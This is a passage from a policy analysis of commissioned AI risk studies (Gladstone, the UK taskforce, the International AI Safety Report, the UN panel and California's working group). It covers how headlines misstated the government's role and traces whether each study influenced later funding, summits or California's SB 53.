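| Commissioner or funder | 6 | 38% |
| No role mentioned | 4 | 25% |

Half of the 12 headlines that gave the government a role got that role wrong. The worst was probably Giant Freakin Robot's *Extinction Level Threat From AI Confirmed By Government Report*. Gladstone wrote the report, not the government, and it described extinction as a worst case without confirming anything. Hot Air's *Govt. Report Warns Dangers of AI at Potential 'Extinction' Levels* (2024) also called it a government report but kept the word "potential". TweakTown attributed the warning to the US government itself, and Bawaba AI called the study a report "by" the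 State Department.

Time, Egan and Common Dreams were among the outlets whose headlines described the government's role correctly. They called the report commissioned, and Fox Business used the headline *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. The New York Post attributed its headline, *AI compared to nuclear weapons and could potentially lead to human extinction*, only to a "report". GZERO named Gladstone but not the government.

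The sample is small, and it is biased because the search terms included "State Department" and "government", which made headlines containing those words more likely to appear. Even if the 16 headlines were a random sample, the true share crediting the government with the findings could be anywhere from about 18% to 61%. The count also can't show whether the disclaimer made a difference, because there was no version of the report without one.

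Several articles with mistaken headlines correctly describe the study as commissioned in their text, including those in Hot Air, TweakTown, Bawaba AI and Giant Freakin Robot. The Daily Mail's *AI poses 'extinction-level' threat* calls it a "State Department report" in the headline and "State Department-commissioned" in the first bullet point. The people producing these pages had the correct information and lost it when they shortened it. Stronger wording on Gladstone's cover would probably not have helped. Time quoted the disclaimer, but only in the fifth paragraph, which many readers never reach.

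Headline writers need a short name that readers recognise, and hardly anyone had heard of Gladstone AI. The report's own title may have made things worse, since governments publish "action plans". beSpacific's *An Action Plan to increase the safety and security of advanced AI* reproduces a promotional text for the report that begins with the State Department's commission and then mentions a "government-wide Action Plan". That phrase presumably meant a plan for the whole government to follow, but readers could easily take it for a plan that the whole government had agreed.

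A report's title may therefore matter more than its disclaimer. "International AI Safety Report" is short enough for a headline and doesn't include any government's name, so an editor has less reason to write that Britain issued the warning. A sponsor of a small, unknown author could ask for a title that includes the author's name and use it in all its statements to the press.

### What each side gains

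A disclaimer gives authors more freedom. If the State Department had needed to endorse every sentence, several agencies would have had to agree on the proposal to make publishing the weights of powerful models punishable by prison. They would probably have cut it or turned it into a call for further study.

Officials also benefit, because they can commission a study of an unwelcome possibility without alarming allies or promising a new law. In an international report, a government can let its nominee comment on a draft without accepting the conclusions. Bengio and colleagues make this easier by stating that the nominees gave "technical feedback only" and that their panel endorses no particular policy.

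A disclaimer is also honest when the sponsor can't check the work, because a department shouldn't appear to vouch for findings it can't assess. Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that it is "standard practice" for national security agencies to commission such reports, particularly on fast-moving technology that the government lacks the capacity to fully understand.

The drawback of a disclaimer is that a sponsor can get credit for taking a danger seriously without ever saying what it thinks of the findings. American agencies have long wanted credit for the work they fund while keeping their distance from it. The U.S. Department of State's 2020 terms required recipients working overseas to display the US flag at least as prominently as any other logo, and to disclaim the department's endorsement in their publications. USAID wanted its logo on all the communications it funded, but told contractors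 who used its stationery to begin their letters by stating that they were contractors.

That makes sense for an aid programme, where the agency wants recognition for a clinic but doesn't want to answer for every leaflet the clinic prints. But with a risk study, the findings are all the sponsor has bought. If the sponsor disclaims them and never responds, the public learns only that someone in government thought the question was worth funding.

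The remedy is to keep the disclaimer and add a deadline for a reply. British governments already work this way with parliamentary select committees, whose reports they are expected to answer within two months. A cover note for a commissioned study could read:

*The department commissioned and paid for this study. The named authors wrote it and are responsible for its contents. Officials commented on a draft, and an annex lists the changes that followed. The study is not government policy. The department will publish a response by the date below.*

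The annex would need exceptions for classified comments, but the authors could still say how many passages were affected. Officials will probably resist the last sentence most, because journalists and legislators can hold them to a date. The reply doesn't have to accept any recommendations. It could reject most of them in a page, or explain which ones belong to another department, and the authors and the public would still learn more than they did from the official who spoke to CNN.

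## What governments did with the studies

When a sponsor doesn't publish a response, outsiders have to look for a study's effects in later speeches, budgets and laws. They can easily see effects that aren't there, because governments did a lot about AI between 2022 and 2026, and a report with dozens of recommendations will match some of those actions by chance.

### A scale of uptake

A simple scale helps to keep claims of influence modest.

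1. *Cited:* officials or legislators mention the study.
2. *Used to frame a decision:* they take their description of the problem, or their list of options, from it.
3. *Funded further work:* the government pays for research, staff or a new body because of it.
4. *Changed a rule or law.*

The steps run roughly from the smallest commitment to the largest, and a study can skip some. Legislators may praise a study in a law's opening lines and use nothing else from it. A briefing may also change a minister's mind without anyone citing it.

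A government measure can resemble a study's recommendation without having been influenced by it. The EU's AI Act and Gladstone's example of a licensing scheme both use a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, but EU negotiators settled on that number in December 2023, three months before Gladstone published its report. Both probably drew on the same public estimates of how much computing power the largest models had used.

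Dates can show that a study came too late to influence a decision, but not that an earlier study did influence it. A citation shows that officials knew about a study, though they may have cited it to support something they had already decided. Officials' accounts help, but sponsors like to say that their money was well spent, and politicians like to credit experts. The best evidence is a series of drafts in which a proposal appears only after the study does, along with confirmation from the person who added it that it came from the study. Of the cases here, only California's comes close to meeting that standard.

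### Gladstone's proposals

None of Gladstone's three most ambitious proposals has become US policy. The table compares these proposals and three of Gladstone's less controversial ideas with later events.

| Proposal, March 2024 | Situation by October 2026 | What predated the report |
|---|---|---|
| A federal agency that licenses advanced AI | No agency; voluntary access to models before release | Voluntary company promises |
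| A legal limit on computing power for training | No limit | A federal reporting threshold, October 2023 |
| An international agency to check compliance | No such agency | UN discussions on AI governance |
| Tighter controls on advanced chips | Controls in place, with several revisions | Major controls, October 2022 |
| Government-funded safety research | A testing centre at NIST | The US AI Safety Institute, announced in November 2023 |
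| A task force to oversee developers | The "Super Intelligence Force", announced in October 2026 | – |

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, comes closest to the licensing proposal but is still far from it. Under the order, developers can choose to give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before its release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing or permits, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Gladstone had wanted companies to ask permission before training such a model.

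Greg Allen's forecast that the government would not ban large training runs without an outside shock has held up well. The Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026 was arguably such a shock, but federal policy on testing remained voluntary afterwards. Mark Beall's super PAC told Time that it wanted AI safety legislation by the end of 2024, but Congress passed none.

The proposal for an international inspectorate fared no better. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, but this is a very different kind of body. According to Brookings, Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation.

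The bottom half of the table is poor evidence that the Gladstone report influenced policy, though it looks better for Gladstone than the top half. Chip controls and government safety research were under way before the report came out. The task force came 31 months after the report, under a different president, and no public evidence connects it to the report.

### The same office's later money

The State Department's later funding is more likely to show the study's influence, because it came from the office that had advertised for the study. By 19 April 2024, when its deadline for questions passed, the department was offering $2 million to protect AI developers against theft and leaks. The deadline fell 53 days after Gladstone delivered its report. The recipients would bring together security specialists and AI developers to agree on good practice, then test the measures at a developer outside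 the United States.

Gladstone's final report could have influenced the notice, since it came out earlier and called for security standards. But the office says it negotiates its projects with the rest of the government before launching them, so planning may well have started before the report arrived. Even then, officials could have drawn on the interim findings from 2023. However, Gladstone mainly proposed rules for developers, whereas the notice offered them help.

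A second notice, with a deadline in November 2024, made $4 million available for work on AI models that design molecules. In the background section, the U.S. Department of State justified the funding by citing journal articles which had shown that models for finding new drugs could also find chemicals as potent as nerve agents. Researchers published the best-known demonstration of this in March 2022, seven months before the department advertised for the study that Gladstone wrote. The office therefore had a good reason to fund this work even without Gladstone's study.

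The U.S. Department of State offered the $4 million again in July 2026, under the same title and with much of the same text. By then the bureau had been renamed and a new president had taken office. Where the department had asked in 2024 for results that built on AI principles from the G7 and the OECD, it now asked for results that "protect national security" and pointed applicants to the administration's research priorities. It also added a requirement that safeguards work on models whose weights anyone can download, and dropped a preference for including more women and under-represented groups.

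The three notices add up to $10 million, forty times the maximum cost of Gladstone's study. The total for actual projects could be much lower, because the 2026 notice may have replaced the 2024 one.

None of the three notices mentions Gladstone where it explains the problem or sets out the objectives. Funding notices often don't say where their ideas came from, so the omission would normally mean little. But the office did cite documents it wanted applicants to follow, including the G7 and OECD texts in the 2024 notice on molecules and a White House budget memo in the 2026 notice. However, the department had publicly distanced itself from Gladstone's report in March 2024, so it had an obvious reason not to mention the report a few weeks later.

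The simplest explanation is that the study and the notices had a common cause. The bureau took an interest in AI in late 2021, paid for an assessment, and then paid for practical projects. The study may have helped officials argue for the projects or choose their topics, or it may have made no difference. The public evidence shows that the State Department acknowledged Gladstone's study, but any claim that the study led to the later funding is a guess.

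### Britain's in-house work

The UK taskforce's influence is much easier to trace, because its researchers worked for the people making the decisions. Its demonstrations were part of the programme at Bletchley, and the government made the team permanent, which puts the taskforce on the third step.

Rishi Sunak announced the permanent institute before the summit and before the taskforce had published much, so he was probably acting more on confidence in the team and concern about the technology than on any particular finding. Legal powers have been harder to secure than funding, and the institute still has no statutory right to test a model.

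### The international report at three summits

Each edition of the International AI Safety Report came out shortly before a summit. The timing gave it an audience, but diplomats had largely finished their work by the time they could read it. The interim report appeared on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul summit opened. The summit's most concrete result was a set of voluntary safety commitments by leading AI companies, and companies don't negotiate such a document in four days. Some companies may have seen drafts of the report, since the chair had consulted widely, but the commitments mostly extended promises that developers had already made.

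When governments met in Paris the following February, they had had the first full report for about two weeks. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the summit's closing statement. Britain had commissioned the report, so agreeing on the science clearly didn't lead governments to agree on what to do. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity and didn't say enough about national security.

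The 2026 edition followed the same pattern, coming out on 3 February, as IISD reported, about two weeks before the summit in New Delhi. The foreword by India's technology minister was a public endorsement by the host, but weak evidence that the report affected what governments agreed there. The US had already withheld its support.

The report's clearest use in lawmaking came in July 2025, when staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had to explain to members why they might regulate AI before the evidence was complete. In *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), they quoted a passage on the evidence dilemma from Yoshua Bengio's report. This puts the report on the second step of the scale, in a legislature that had no part in commissioning it. The ban on recommendations probably helped, because the staff could quote the report as a neutral description of the problem.

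Repeated use of the studies may also have gradually moved international forums towards a shared list of risks. Participants at a July 2026 meeting that Brookings helped to organise thought this was happening, partly because of Bengio's report and the UN panel's. They work on AI governance, so they are well placed to notice such a change, but they are also more likely than most officials to have read the reports and may overestimate their influence.

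### The UN panel in Geneva

The UN panel presented its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

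According to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, the Dialogue took up the panel's findings in four themed discussions. The report came out only five days before the meeting, so its findings could inform the discussions but could hardly have determined the themes, which the co-chairs had designed during months of consultation with governments.

The co-chairs' summary, published in September, suggests that delegates were selective. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists its four areas of emerging agreement:

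- AI has great promise, which governments should weigh against its risks.
- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills separate countries.
- Human rights need protection, especially those of children.
- No government or company can govern AI alone.

The panel had covered all of this, but it had also warned of catastrophic harm. On the day the panel's findings came out, Bengio said science could not guarantee that increasingly capable AI would not cause such harm, Xinhua reported. None of the four areas deals specifically with that danger, probably in part because governments had other priorities. In the consultations before Geneva, governments ranked building capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first, according to Brookings.

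Although the panel was barred from making recommendations, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged leaders to act on the report's evidence "together, and without delay". Leaving the conclusion to a politician is a practical way round the ban, and it means a government can reject his conclusion without rejecting the scientists' findings about the danger.

Brookings reports that the US took part in Geneva at working level, five months after voting against the panel's membership. The US was also putting effort into its own forum. In late June, the US and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington that favoured a pro-growth approach to AI. China took the opposite position on the UN's role. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from the July meeting in Shanghai, called for support for both the panel and the Dialogue. Chinese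 support may help the panel in many developing countries but won't make it more popular in Washington.

The Geneva meeting was a discussion and produced no negotiated agreement, so the panel has not yet had a proper chance to influence one, though it may soon. The co-chairs of the next Dialogue, in May 2027, must hold talks between governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities, which will feed into a UN review that September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). If the agreed text uses wording from the panel's reports, the panel will have reached the second step. The center also warned, in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), that a process open to every country tends to settle on the least that all of them can accept.

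### California's working group and SB 53

California's report on frontier AI is the only study covered here that demonstrably helped to change a law. It grew out of the veto of SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that the state legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans before training, keep the ability to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee them. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* called the bill "target No. 1 for Silicon Valley lobbyists".

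Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected to "a solution that is not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give people a false sense of security, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law. What to Know About SB53*. He then appointed a group of experts to provide the analysis he said was missing.

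Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who ran the Carnegie Endowment. Li had lobbied against SB 1047, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Her opposition made the group more useful to supporters of a law, because opponents could not easily dismiss its conclusions as the work of people who had always wanted regulation.

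The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments and issued the final version on 17 June, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out principles under the motto "trust but verify" and doesn't endorse a bill. The group told legislators which kinds of rule the evidence supported and left the drafting to them, an approach somewhere between Gladstone's detailed plan and Bengio's refusal to recommend anything.

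An early version of Wiener's new bill, SB 53, written before the group had reported, stated an intention to pass safeguards that might include the group's findings, according to a summary by LegiPlex (2025). In February Wiener said he was "closely monitoring" the group's work. On 9 July, 22 days after the final report, he announced amendments that greatly expanded the bill. Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, said the amendments would turn the group's recommendations into law. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill in the same way and added further changes that it attributed to the report.

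Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), refer to the group twice and credit it with "sound principles". The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) says the law "builds on recommendations" from the report. The group's leaders were slightly more reserved in the same announcement, writing that the law "moves us towards" their principles.

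The dates, the citations and the officials' accounts are consistent, but they don't show how much of the report remained in the final law. That law differs from the committee's July version in several places.

| Subject | Committee version, July 2025 | Law, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety plan | Developers above 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in revenue | The same computing threshold, with $500 million in revenue |
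| Outside checks | Annual audits from 2030 | Companies disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | The same deadlines |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Published assessments | Confidential summaries to the state's emergency office |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees |

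The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million in one draft to $1 million, according to the California Legislature. The audits were the biggest loss. The committee had added them to carry out the group's advice on outside assessment, and they were the most obvious way to provide the verification in "trust but verify". ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, points out that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

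According to a CalMatters transcript, supporters nevertheless told legislators that the last amendments, which they had negotiated with the governor's staff, brought the bill closer to the group's recommendations. Their claim had some basis, since those amendments extended some transparency duties to smaller developers. But people had now described versions of the bill both with and without audits as faithful to the same report. Broad principles leave room for bargaining, which makes them easy to adopt but also makes it hard to tell when a government has ignored them.

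Most of what became law didn't originate with the group. MultiState was surprised by how closely the draft report's principles resembled the final version of SB 1047. That bill, which was vetoed, had included published safety plans and outside assessment. Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from shortly before the signing, says SB 53 "codifies" commitments that the big developers had already made voluntarily.

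The California Report on Frontier AI Policy helped separate the parts of SB 1047 that Newsom could accept from the parts he couldn't. The new law, SB 53, included transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, but left out the state board, the ban on dangerous releases and the compulsory shutdown capability. Newsom could then sign a bill that resembled part of the one he had rejected and explain that experts had done the analysis in between. Commissioned studies probably have this effect quite often, but it is rarely so well documented.

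### Why some studies led to action

Several factors could explain the difference between California and Gladstone. California used an expert group, and its sponsor could sign a law. A bill was already waiting when the report came out, the same governor was in office throughout, and most of the recommendations had support. Gladstone's position was worse on all these points, so comparing the two can't show which factors mattered, though the other cases help a little.

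| Study | Could the sponsor act on it? | Was a decision waiting? | Highest documented step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gladstone | Only on a small part | An internal one, with no known outcome | Acknowledged by the sponsor |
| UK taskforce | Yes | Yes, on the summit and the team's future | Funded further work |
| International AI Safety Report | Only within the UK | Three summits, with little time to read it | Framed a decision, in California |
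| UN panel | No | A discussion | Cited |
| California group | Yes | Yes, on a bill | Changed a law |

The form of the commission can't fully explain what governments did with the studies. California, the UN and Bengio all used expert panels, with very different results, and an in-house team did better than two of the three.

Political change also explains less than one might expect. The licensing agency Gladstone proposed made no progress in the ten months between the report and President Trump's inauguration, even though the White House was more sympathetic to regulation then. The State Department's project on molecules continued under the new president with new wording, and Britain's institute continued after a change of government. New administrations seem to find it easier to rename a small programme than to abolish it, though a proposal for a powerful regulator needs much more political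 support.

Prior support is a serious alternative explanation for policy changes that seem to result from studies. Everything that California adopted had backing in the legislature, and much of it was common practice among large developers. Gladstone's most popular ideas were also the ones that governments had already started on. But support alone wasn't enough in 2024, when SB 1047 passed the legislature but did not become law.

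SB 1047 and SB 53 come closest to a controlled comparison, with the same senator, the same governor and many of the same ideas. The report was one important change between the two attempts, but the second bill was also much weaker. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its approach "very light-touch", and Newsom might have signed a bill that weak without any report. The models had also become more capable, which was another reason to act.

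The best explanation seems to be that the sponsor had the authority to act on the study and would soon have to make a decision, as was true in both cases that got past the second step. This is plausible because an official who must sign or veto a bill by a certain date has a reason to read the report. But the explanation rests on only two successes, and sponsors with power may commission studies when they already intend to act. Newsom, for example, had promised safety rules in his veto message before the group existed.

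The five cases show that the use of an expert panel isn't a sufficient explanation by itself, but they are too few to rank the other explanations, especially when the favourable conditions tend to occur together. A few internal documents would help more than another comparison. For Gladstone, the most useful would be the bureau's record of whether it decided to add AI to its list of monitored risks and what officials had read beforehand.
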